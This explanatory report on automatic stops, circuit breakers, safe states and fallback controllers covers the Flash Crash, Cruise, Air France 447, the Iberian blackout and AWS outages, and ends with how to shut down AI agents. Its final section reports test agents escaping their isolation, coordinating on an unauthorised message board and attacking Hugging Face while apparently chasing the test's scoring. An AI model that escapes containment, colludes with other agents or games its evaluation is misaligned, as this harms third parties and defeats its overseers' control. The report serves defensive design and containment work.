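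At 2:32 p.m., with prices already falling, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The group used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the group more than five hours, using a combination of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price.

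High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within moments, were probably among the first buyers. They soon began to sell too, and passed contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, which made the algorithm sell faster. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The algorithm's rule treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but buyers had almost disappeared.

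By 2:45:28, the E-Mini had lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then paused trading in it for five seconds. Some of the pressure to sell eased, buyers came back, and prices stabilised and began to rise soon after trading resumed. The original selling algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts by that point, and it kept selling until 2:51 p.m. while prices recovered. A single event can't prove that prices would have kept falling otherwise, but the timing makes the pause the most likely reason the fall ended when it did.

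Many individual shares kept falling. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had their own automatic stops, which paused their systems when prices moved too far. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real and whether the firm could still manage the risk. Some firms returned cautiously, but many withdrew completely. Anyone who then sold "at the market" got whatever price remained, which in some cases was a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

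Each pause made sense for the firm that used it, but together the pauses removed the buyers that the market needed. That lesson holds even though US prosecutors later also blamed Navinder Sarao, a London trader who admitted in 2016 to placing large orders that he intended to cancel.

Investors' stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once it has fallen by a set amount, added to the selling. *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (2026) models how such orders can set each other off:

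*p* = *p*₀ − λΦ(*d*)

In this model, *p* is the logarithm of the price and *p*₀ is what it would have been without forced selling. The drawdown *d* is the fall from a reference price, Φ(*d*) is the share of stop-loss orders that a fall of that size triggers, and λ is how far the price would drop if all of them sold. Suppose λ is about 10% and news lowers the price by 2%. This triggers 30% of the orders, which brings the fall to 5%. If a 5% fall triggers 60% of the orders, the total reaches 8%, and so on. If the process ends with 90% of the orders triggered, the initial 2% fall has grown to 11%.

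This is a reason for a trip to stop a system from acting rather than set off another large action. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a hard limit stopped each trading agent after it had lost 3% of a full position but left it holding its shares. When the share's true value fell by 8%, 400 agents without controls pushed the price a further 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. With the limit and the automatic halt, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. Real markets contain many other kinds of trader, so the figures do not carry over directly.

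### Circuit breakers for the whole market

US stock exchanges also have "circuit breakers", which halt trading in all shares at once. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15, unless either fall happens at or after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall closes the market for the rest of the day.

According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from six trading and investment firms, the exchanges arrived at these thresholds by correcting earlier mistakes. The first breakers, in 1988, halted trading when the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell by 250 points, which was then about 12%. As the index rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the first threshold to 350 points in 1997, but when the index fell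 that far in October, it had lost only 4.5%. The industry decided that this threshold was too sensitive and moved to 10%, 20% and 30%.

The Flash Crash did not reach those thresholds, as the Dow fell by about 9%. A slightly deeper fall would not have triggered a halt either, because the rules excluded halts for a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. In 2012, regulators approved the present thresholds, which lie between the two earlier sets.

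For single shares, the exchanges introduced "limit-up/limit-down" bands. For most large companies, the bands lie 5% above and below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. Nobody can trade outside the bands, so they block orders at a penny while normal trading continues. If the price stays at either band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

On 24 August 2015, after Chinese shares fell sharply, the S&P 500 dropped about 5% at the opening, too little to trigger a market-wide halt. The price bands on individual securities caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, by the SEC staff's count. Some funds sold for far less than the shares they held were worth. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with its holdings, but that is difficult when some of the holdings are also paused and have no current price.

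As Covid-19 spread in March 2020, the 7% market-wide breaker halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, the third time one second after the opening. It stopped trading in over 9,000 securities. The Working Group found that prices became steadier after trading resumed, and concluded that the halts had worked as intended and done no harm. However, its members run or use the breakers, and it had no similar days without halts for comparison. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that the single-share bands paused more than 28% of the stocks on the two main exchanges in March, up from 1.4% in January.

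CME did not receive the automatic halt messages, so its staff stopped trading by hand when they heard about the halts on a conference call. They were about a minute late each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts during those delays. The breaker received the index through three data feeds, but all three carried the same company's calculation, so the Working Group recommended adding a second, independent calculation.

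The exchanges test the breakers four times a year. Preparations for a test in 2019 revealed that the exchanges had different plans for reopening the day after a 20% fall. They had agreed on a single procedure by March 2020.

On 4 April 2025, after the US announced new tariffs, the S&P 500 closed down almost 6% without reaching the first threshold. On 3 June 2024, a faulty input with incorrect price bands led to pauses in about 40 securities, and Berkshire Hathaway's main shares, worth over $600,000 each, appeared to trade at $185. The exchange cancelled the trades.

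### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Some economists object that a circuit breaker can cause the panic it is meant to prevent. In this "magnet effect", investors who fear they will soon be unable to sell may sell now, which pushes the price towards the threshold.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market with and without a breaker. A halt forces investors to keep their shares while news continues to arrive, so they want to hold fewer as a halt becomes more likely, and the price has to fall until someone will buy. In E-Mini trading data from 2013 to 2020, the researchers found that prices became more volatile, large drops more likely and trading heavier as the market approached a threshold, as the model predicts. But the same changes tend to occur in any steep fall, so the data alone can't show how far investors were reacting to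 a possible halt rather than to the news.

China's experience is the most striking case for the objection. In January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day at 7%. The breaker was triggered on two of its first four days, and the authorities abolished it. Wang, Kim and colleagues conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so investors who returned after the first halt had good reason to expect that they would soon be unable to sell until the next day. US exchanges suspected a similar problem in October 1997, when their thresholds were close together and the second one closed the market.

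The evidence from March 2020 mostly suggests that halt thresholds do not attract prices. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, though it is the exchanges' trade body and so not neutral. The Working Group noted that prices fell further after each halt but never reached 13%, and inferred that neither the 7% nor the 13% threshold had attracted them. This is weak evidence about the 7% threshold, which can halt trading only once a day, because any rush towards it would come before that halt. Better evidence comes from 11 March, when the index fell 6.07% and then turned back without triggering a halt.

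Dong, Chen and colleagues, in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, examined nine halts in six countries that month. Price movements accelerated before the limits, as the magnet effect predicts, but in most cases trading volume fell, which seems more consistent with buyers stepping back than with sellers rushing in. Laboratory participants in *An experimental study of circuit breakers* traded earlier when the market might close, but prices strayed no further from the asset's true value. Magnani and Munro (2018), in *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers*, found that breakers could have perverse effects on trading when participants had poor information.

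More recent studies use better methods to measure what happens after a pause. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, studied the 500 most valuable firms on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2014 to 2021. Tokyo sets its thresholds in yen, so shares with different prices need different percentage moves to trigger a pause. This let them separate the effect of a pause from that of the shock that triggered it. Pauses reduced later volatility and made trading cheaper, although they helped less with volatile shares that had been falling, especially when the whole market was down. An earlier study of Nasdaq by Hautsch and Horvath found more volatility after pauses. Tokyo's rules may explain part of the difference, because traders there can keep placing orders during a pause, and enough orders on the other side can end it early. Neither study establishes whether traders rush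 to sell before a pause.

The magnet effect therefore seems to depend on the design. It is most plausible where thresholds are tight, close together and trigger a long closure, and there is little sign of it at the US threshold of 7%. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen, who helped develop the model, said that a country with more volatile prices needs wider thresholds. He also advised regulators to look for direct signs that a market has stopped working, instead of relying on price alone.

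Unlike neutrons in a reactor, people can anticipate an automatic stop, which can produce a magnet effect. AI agents that trade or bargain with one another may anticipate it too. The retailer should therefore keep its threshold private, since a fraudster who knew that the agent stopped at 100 refunds a minute could claim 90 without triggering the stop.

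## Choosing a safe state and a fallback controller

An automatic stop is useful only if a stopped system does less harm than a running one. That is nearly always true of a power press, which stamps parts out of sheet metal. When the press stops, a brake holds the ram, and a hand left in the machine is out of danger. An aircraft at 35,000 feet must keep moving forward to stay up, so whatever fails, a pilot or an automatic system has to keep flying it until it lands.

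A system's safe state is the condition in which it does least harm after a fault. The press is safe when it is standing still, and the aircraft when it is parked on the ground, which may be hours away. Standing still is not always safe for the press, though. If the ram has trapped someone's hand, stopping it keeps the hand trapped, so the press also needs a way to raise the ram.

### Stopping, carrying on and doing less

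After a fault, a fail-safe design often has to abandon the task. A fail-operational design still completes it, usually by using spare components. In degraded operation, the system keeps working but does less or runs more slowly.

If a single fault occurs during an automatic landing, a "fail-passive" autopilot disconnects without disturbing the aircraft's path and leaves the landing to the pilot. The pilot must therefore be able to see the runway before the aircraft gets too low. A fail-operational autopilot finishes the landing by itself, so airlines can use it in thicker fog. It costs more because it needs spare computers to outvote a faulty one.

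Cruise, a robotaxi company that belonged mostly to General Motors, divided degraded operation into five states. They appear in an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator:

| State | Fault | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Harmless | Finishes its shift |
| DS2 | Tolerable, in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
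| DS3 | Threatens the car's ability to drive | Pulls over at the roadside and parks |
| DS4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually under a backup system and steers clear of places such as intersections |
| DS5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The roadside is a better place to stop than the middle of a lane, but a car that has lost its main driving system may not get there safely. The best safe state that a system can reach therefore depends on what still works. Designers can look for it by asking:

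1. What continues after the system stops, as the heat from a reactor's fuel does?
2. Who depends on the system? Switching off a ventilator stops the patient's breathing.
3. Can the system reach the state with the parts that still work?
4. Is the state still acceptable if the system has misjudged its situation?
5. How long can the system stay there?
6. What happens if every unit enters the state at once?
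7. How does the system get out again, and who decides when?

Stopping the refund agent completely is safe for a while. Customers have to wait, but EU law gives a retailer 14 days to refund someone who cancels an online purchase. For a longer stop, the retailer could prepare a simple program that pays refunds only to the original card, only after the warehouse has scanned the goods, and at most ten times a minute. Even if every payment were wrong, the loss would be about €800 a minute, and staff would have 100 minutes to notice instead of 30 seconds.

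### Cruise: the wrong safe state after a collision

After a collision, a Cruise car either pulled over out of traffic or stopped where it was, depending on how its software classified the collision. The company described this behaviour in a recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise's filing includes an analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, that explains why the car moved again. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side collision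 and made the car pull over, whereas a frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to end up, but its map showed the lane's edge in the wrong place.

Her trapped body made one of the wheels turn out of step with the others. This put the car into a degraded state, and it stopped three seconds later. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff had connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving. Koopman argues that a brief wait for their help would have been justified, even if it disrupted traffic. He suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have influenced the design.

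The industry calls the state that the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this name overstates how safe the state is, since the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Cruise's design also relied on the car to judge whether it was safe to move, which is hardest just after a collision, when a person may be too close for the car's sensors to see. Wrongly moving may kill someone, while wrongly staying put blocks a lane, so the better default is to stay put until a person has looked, except on a railway crossing. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and told NHTSA that the defect made the car try to pull over when it should have remained stationary.

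### Air France 447: a sudden handover

Many systems have no automatic fallback and hand control to a person. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The aircraft had five flight control computers and three probes, but this redundancy did not protect it because all three probes were of the same type and iced up at about the same time. This common-cause failure left the computers without a reliable airspeed.

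The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled (its wings no longer produced enough lift). It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

The BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, found that the speed readings were wrong for less than a minute. The aircraft would have remained safe if the crew had held the nose angle and engine power at suitable fixed settings. But the pilots had not practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The stall warning also misled them, because it stopped when the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. Lowering the nose, which was the right response,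 could therefore set the warning off again.

Disconnecting the autopilot was defensible, because with a false airspeed it could have stalled the aircraft. But the crew had to take over just as they lost their speed readings and their protection against stalling. A person is an adequate fallback only if they can make the system safe in the time left, starting from the state it is in when they take over. An automatic fallback that held the aircraft's pitch and engine power steady for a minute would have given the pilots time to understand the fault.

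### When protective actions spread the fault

High voltage can damage a power station's equipment, so the station disconnects from the grid when the voltage exceeds a limit. This is a safe state for the station but not necessarily for the grid. A connected station can help hold the voltage down, and the grid loses that help when the station disconnects. The power lines also carry less current, which pushes the voltage up and brings other stations closer to their own limits.

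At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, describes this as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. Its expert panel's final report lists many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and rapid drops in power stations' output. According to ENTSO-E, these led to fast voltage rises and cascading disconnections. At 12:32:57 a disconnection in Granada removed 355 MW of generation, and 24 seconds later Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. Power was restored after 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

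The grid's fallback was designed for a different kind of failure. Automatic load shedding cuts off some consumers when there is too little generation and the grid's frequency falls. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that it operated in both countries but could not stop a collapse caused by overvoltage. Cutting off consumers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

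Germany dealt with a similar hazard before it caused a blackout. Its rules had required solar installations to disconnect as soon as the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz, slightly above the normal 50. By about 2011 there were so many installations that a rise to that level could have removed far more generation than the 3,000 MW that continental Europe's reserves were meant to cover. The government ordered owners to reset hundreds of thousands of installations so that they would disconnect at different frequencies.

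Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a comparable failure in northern Virginia on 20 October 2025. AWS uses load balancers to spread traffic over many servers, and a health check removes any that seem to have failed. If the checks suggest trouble in one group of data centres, traffic moves automatically to the others. That morning, newly started servers went into service before their network connections were ready. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, healthy equipment failed its check, passed the next one and failed again. The constant changes overloaded the checking system, which delayed its checks and triggered the automatic failover. The failover removed working capacity, leaving some applications with too little to carry their traffic.

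AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought the healthy equipment back and ended the connection errors. AWS then announced a "velocity control", which limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. This limit is sensible because, although a single failed check probably means a broken server, several failures at once may well come from a fault in the check itself. Removing servers also puts more load on the rest. If ten servers each run at 60% of capacity and the health check removes four, the other six run at 100%, and removing a fifth overloads those that remain.

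Leaving a safe state can also cause problems. One AWS outage began at night with a fault in a database service, which AWS repaired by 2:25 the next morning. The system that manages its physical servers then tried to re-register a huge number of them at once, and the registrations expired before it could finish. According to AWS, engineers had no established procedure for this. They slowed the incoming work and restarted selected machines, and the last server was registered at 5:28 a.m., about three hours after the repair.

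### The Simplex architecture

Some systems need an automatic fallback that does more than stop. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, a simple controller stands ready to take over from a complicated one. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers safely. Today they also use it with neural networks, whose behaviour is too complex to verify fully. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe three components: a main controller that performs well but that nobody can guarantee, a runtime monitor, and a simple fallback controller. They work together as follows:

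1. The main controller proposes an action, such as a steering angle or a speed.
2. The monitor checks the state of the system, and sometimes the proposed action too.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the system safe afterwards, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the monitor disconnects the main controller and the fallback takes over.
5. Once the system is safe again by a comfortable margin, the monitor may return control to the main controller.

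The margin in the last step prevents the monitor from switching back and forth, as AWS's health checks did.

The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose that a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards an obstacle. It takes 0.5 seconds for the brakes to respond, and they then slow the car by 5 m/s every second. With *v* for the speed, *t* for the delay and *a* for the braking rate, the distance it needs is:

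stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*)

This gives 7.5 + 22.5, or 30 m, so the monitor must switch while the obstacle is at least that far away. On a wet road, where the car brakes at only 2.5 m/s², the distance is 7.5 + 45, or 52.5 m. A monitor set for a dry road would switch at 30 m, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 38 km/h. If the monitor checks only five times a second, the car can travel 3 m between checks, so the monitor must switch 3 m earlier.

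The same reasoning applies to systems that cannot just brake. Engineers try to work out the recoverable region, which is all the states from which the fallback can bring the system to safety. The monitor must switch to the fallback before the system leaves this region. For simple systems, engineers can calculate a region that is certain to be recoverable, though it may be smaller than the true one. Another method, reachability analysis, predicts every state the system could reach from its present one, but it may take too much computing power to run in real time. For complicated systems, designers often settle for fixed limits on speed and distance.

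The fallback and the monitor also need protection from faults in the main controller. Nesti and his co-authors ran everything on one chip but kept the neural network strictly separate from the monitor and the fallback. The network ran under Linux, while the other two ran in a protected part that handled the sensors and motors. The monitor could switch to the fallback if the network's output was too late, just as it would if the output was dangerous.

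*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, 2026) sets out the assumptions behind a safety guarantee. The monitor must never approve an unsafe action, and it must be working under the conditions for which its designers verified it. The system must start in a state from which the fallback has a safe action, and that action must always lead to another such state. If these assumptions hold, the proof takes a few lines, because every action is either approved by the monitor or is the fallback's safe action. Almost all the work is therefore in making sure the assumptions hold.

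For instance, their monitor for self-driving cars is guaranteed to detect an obstacle only if the obstacle is tall enough for its distance. This limits the car's speed. If detection is guaranteed only within 40 m, the car in the example must stay below 13 m/s on a wet road. The guarantee is weakest for low objects, which would include a person lying in the road.

### Correcting single actions

An earlier version of that monitor could respond only by stopping the car, which made it overcautious even when the main controller had no fault. In Bansal and colleagues' version, the monitor reports which limit the main controller's action would break and requests another action. It overrides the controller only if the second proposal is also unsafe. They also let the monitor use the main system's lane detection, which safety standards normally prohibit. They argue this is acceptable if lane detection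 and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's output. The two may still share a camera, though, and heavy rain could cause errors in both at once.

Shielding is a more general way to correct one action at a time and leave the main controller in charge. Designers usually compute a shield in advance from a simplified model of the system. They list the forbidden states, then keep adding states from which the system might be unable to avoid one already listed, until there are none left to add. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a state on the list. Suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of charge per step and must not run out before it reaches its charger. If it is ten steps away with 11 units left, the shield blocks a step in the wrong direction, which would leave it 11 steps away with ten units.

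A control barrier function does a similar job for systems that change continuously. Designers choose a function *h* of the system's state that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of danger. They then require that:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α × *h*

The constant α determines how quickly the system may approach the edge. For a robot moving towards a wall, *h* can be the distance left before it comes too close. If α is 0.5 per second, the robot may move at up to 5 m/s when it has 10 m left, at 1 m/s when it has 2 m left, and not at all at the edge. If the main controller commands 3 m/s with 2 m left, a filter changes the command to the nearest permitted speed, 1 m/s. This simple version assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. For a car, *h* must also allow for the braking distance.

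Corrections interrupt a system less than a handover does, and they suit a main controller that is usually right. They work poorly when that controller has broken down, because it still chooses the actions and may push against the limit repeatedly. Corrections can also leave two robots stuck in a corridor if each is prevented from approaching the other. Designers can combine the two methods by using a filter to correct occasional errors and a fallback controller that takes over when the filter intervenes too often.

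### Evidence from fighter aircraft and learned controllers

The best-known fallback used in flight takes over from a human. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It uses a digital terrain map to constantly calculate the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard. When that path would come too close to the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. This is the same test as in Simplex, except that the pilot is the main controller.

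In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled his aircraft out of a steep dive. The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credit the system with saving more than ten pilots. Both have an interest in its success, but an aircraft diving with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly crash. The system has an easier task than a self-driving car, since the ground does not move and a map can show where it is.

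Its designers ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. They made the system wait until almost the last moment, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. A more cautious system would leave a larger margin for error, but it would also interrupt deliberate low flying, and pilots might turn it off.

For learned controllers, the evidence still comes mainly from laboratories and simulations. Nesti and colleagues tested their design on a small rover and on a pendulum that a motor keeps balanced upright. The pendulum would fall if the motor stopped, so the fallback has to keep balancing it. They report that the fallback prevented faults in the learned component from causing failures in both systems. These tests show that the method can work on real hardware, though a pendulum is far easier to model than a street.

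A monitor can be effective and still check for the wrong thing. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated cars that received faulty instructions, such as to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. Each method faced 108 trials:

| Monitor | Missions that succeeded | Missions in which it detected that the task was at risk |
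|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety | 44% | 0% |
| Checks the mission's current state | 44% | 41% |
| Predicts driving safety and the mission's progress | 73% | 59% |

The Simplex monitor checked only for dangers such as collisions, so it would not flag a safe drive to the wrong place. The monitor that checked the mission's current state detected many of the faults, but often too late to save the mission. Predicting the result of each instruction gave the fallback time to act. Tsai and Hariri tested their monitor on the kind of faults it was built to find, and over a quarter of its missions still failed, so the failure rate in a real fleet could be higher.

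### Limits of monitors and fallbacks

A monitor relies on sensor data and a model of the world to judge whether a system is safe. If both are wrong, it may allow a dangerous action or force one, as on the Boeing 737 MAX, where an automatic function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that errors in perception inevitably carry over into the monitor's model. They recommend that components report "unknown" when they are unsure, instead of passing on a guess as a fact. A monitor can then respond cautiously. The Cruise car, for example, could have stayed where it was once it had lost track of the pedestrian.

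A check can also go out of date. The AWS outage began when a program checked once, at the start, that its list of network addresses was newer than the one in use, and was then delayed. When it finally installed its list, it replaced an even newer one that another program had installed in the meantime. A clean-up routine then deleted the old list, and with it every address for the database service. A monitor should check immediately before the action, or make sure nothing can change between the check and the action.

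Fallbacks often activate when a system stops responding but not when it returns bad data. During the same outage, AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned. The site was designed to bypass a system that holds account details if that system failed to respond. But AWS reports that the system returned invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

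The opposite problem is a fallback that takes over too often. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million wrongly stops the car, a car that drives ten hours a day will stop for no reason about every three days, and a fleet of 1,000 will have about 360 such stops a day. Requiring two alarms in a row would prevent many of these stops, though a car moving at 15 m/s would travel another 1.5 m before the fallback took over. It would not prevent stops caused by a plastic bag that looks like an obstacle for several seconds.

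False stops are dangerous in traffic and, like false trips, they give people a reason to disable the safeguard. Sometimes disabling it is the right decision. AWS's engineers ended the connection errors by switching off automatic failover, and they switched it back on at 2:09 p.m., shortly after the servers had recovered. If a group of data centres had really failed during the four and a half hours it was off, an engineer would probably have had to notice and redirect the traffic by hand.

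## Stopping AI agents and dealing with what they have set in motion

A fallback controller can take over a car because every action passes through the same brakes and steering. An AI agent acts through many separate systems, and some of them carry on after the agent stops. As Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains, an agent consists of an AI model and a program called a harness, which connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Ending the harness's process prevents that copy of the agent from taking another step, but several things can outlast it:

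| What remains | For the refund agent | How to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions already sent | Payments waiting in the payment service's queue | Freeze or cancel them in the queue |
| Other agents and scheduled jobs | A helper agent that emails customers, or a nightly job that retries failed payments | Stop each one, using a list that the agent cannot edit |
| Valid credentials | A key that lets any program holding it make payments | Revoke the key at the payment service |
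| Copies elsewhere | A test version on another server, still connected to live accounts | Find the copy and cut its access |

Ending the process can also leave a job half done. If the agent has paid a refund but not yet recorded it, the refund still looks unpaid, and whoever takes over may pay it again. To prevent this, the retailer can give every refund a unique reference and have the payment service reject a second payment with the same reference.

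### Stopping the refund agent with payments pending

Suppose the retailer holds every refund for an hour before the money leaves its account. At 2 p.m. a software update makes the agent stop checking whether customers have returned their goods. An employee notices at 3:30. The agent is still issuing only seven refunds a minute, so the automatic stop has not triggered. Since the update it has issued 630 refunds, of which 210 have gone out and 420 are waiting. If one in five is wrong, the retailer has already paid 42 wrong refunds, worth €3,360, and can still stop 84, worth €6,720.

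The employee should then work through these steps:

1. Block new actions. The payment service refuses all instructions from the agent and from anything the agent started. This works even if part of the agent is still running. The payment service should also freeze the queue at this point, because seven held payments leave it every minute.
2. Revoke credentials. These include the agent's keys, its open sessions and any access it passed to helpers. Staff need credentials of their own to manage the queue, because the agent's no longer work.
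3. Cut network and model access. This can stop helpers and copies that staff have not yet found. Staff should save the logs and working files, which they will need to find out what happened.
4. Cancel pending transactions. Cancelling all 420 payments would make 336 customers with valid claims wait. It is better to compare the frozen payments with the warehouse's scans, release those that match and cancel the rest after a check. Five operators would need 84 minutes to go through all 420 by hand, but a program can do the comparison in seconds and leave them only the doubtful cases.
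5. Check and repair what the agent did. Staff compare the 210 completed payments with the warehouse's records too, and try to recover the wrong ones. They should work from the payment service's list, not the agent's own log. They also have to correct emails that promised a refund and reopen orders that the agent closed.
6. Restart under authority. Someone who is not responsible for the backlog approves the restart, once staff have fixed the fault and dealt with the old queue. The agent gets new credentials and handles a small number of requests at first.

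The first three steps need little judgement, so the retailer can prepare them as a single command that takes seconds. If staff instead spent ten minutes on them and left the queue running, another 70 payments would go out, about 14 of them wrong. Repairs can take days, and some will fail.

This order suits cases where the agent does harm through a system that the agent's owner controls. If the agent is acting on somebody else's computers, the owner can't block its actions there, so cutting its network access comes first.

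### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber-security skills got past the controls meant to isolate them and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary of its findings, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them then took part in the attack. METR judged in its August report that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, so this may be an extreme case of pursuing a proxy objective too far.

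According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, also published in August, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and moved to contain them. A faster stop button would have made little difference during the attack, because OpenAI apparently did not know it was happening.

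Stopping any one agent would have left hundreds running, and testing agents one at a time would not have shown what they could do together. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the incident doesn't indicate how often agents in ordinary use exceed their limits. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

### The UK's advice on containing agents

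On 20 August, after this and other incidents, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organisations that run autonomous agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. Most of the advice concerns preparations that an organisation has to make long before it needs to stop anything.

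The NCSC wants agents always to run in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, computers and networks they can reach. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes a four-level scale for network access, which runs from an agent that can connect to anything to one that has no outside connection and uses a locally run model. When an agent needs the network, the NCSC recommends blocking every connection by default and permitting only those that the task requires. It also warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the sandbox, so a high-risk agent needs several layers of isolation. This warning fits what happened at OpenAI, where isolation was the control that failed.

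Each agent should have its own identity, separate from any person's, and credentials that expire as soon as practical. Expiry is a fail-safe because it doesn't depend on anyone acting, and it also covers copies and helpers that people have forgotten. But it is too slow to be the main safeguard, since even a 15-minute credential would give a runaway refund agent time to pay out €2.4 million. Earlier NCSC guidance, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, also recommends revoking extra access as soon as a task is complete.

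For riskier uses, the NCSC recommends naming the people or groups responsible for an agent and monitoring it in real time. Organisations should protect the agent's logs from alteration, and may want to run it only in office hours until its controls have been shown to work. Turner reports that the NCSC also encourages organisations to make an agent's traffic easy for outsiders to trace, for example by identifying the organisation in the agent's messages. If OpenAI's agents had carried such a label, Hugging Face might have been able to alert OpenAI days earlier. An agent that evades its controls may also lose or remove the label, so the network should add it.

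Organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. The NCSC says this may take more than ending the process, and recommends controls that quickly cut the agent's access to the network and its connection to the model. Instructions to the agent are not enough, and can even be lost during a long task when the software condenses earlier text to make room. The NCSC therefore suggests repeating critical instructions and backing them up with technical controls.

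This advice is expert judgement about a new technology, without evidence of how much each measure reduces harm. It is also easier to follow for a few agents than for hundreds. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert suggests that organisations list all their agents, divide them into small groups and use their cloud provider's controls to revoke a group's access.

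### Stand-down drills

An organisation can test these arrangements with a stand-down drill, in which it orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access and are no longer doing anything. Homeland Security News Wire argues that agents should have no access to an organisation's systems until they have passed one, and that agents that work as a team should take it together.

For the refund agent, the retailer could run the drill on a copy of its systems with play money. The agent should be in the middle of its work, with payments in the queue, a helper sending emails and a retry job due to start. After giving the stop command, staff would:

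- record the time until the last payment, email or file change, which matters more than the time until the process ends;
- try the agent's old keys and open sessions from another computer;
- wait until after the retry job's start time to make sure that it doesn't run;
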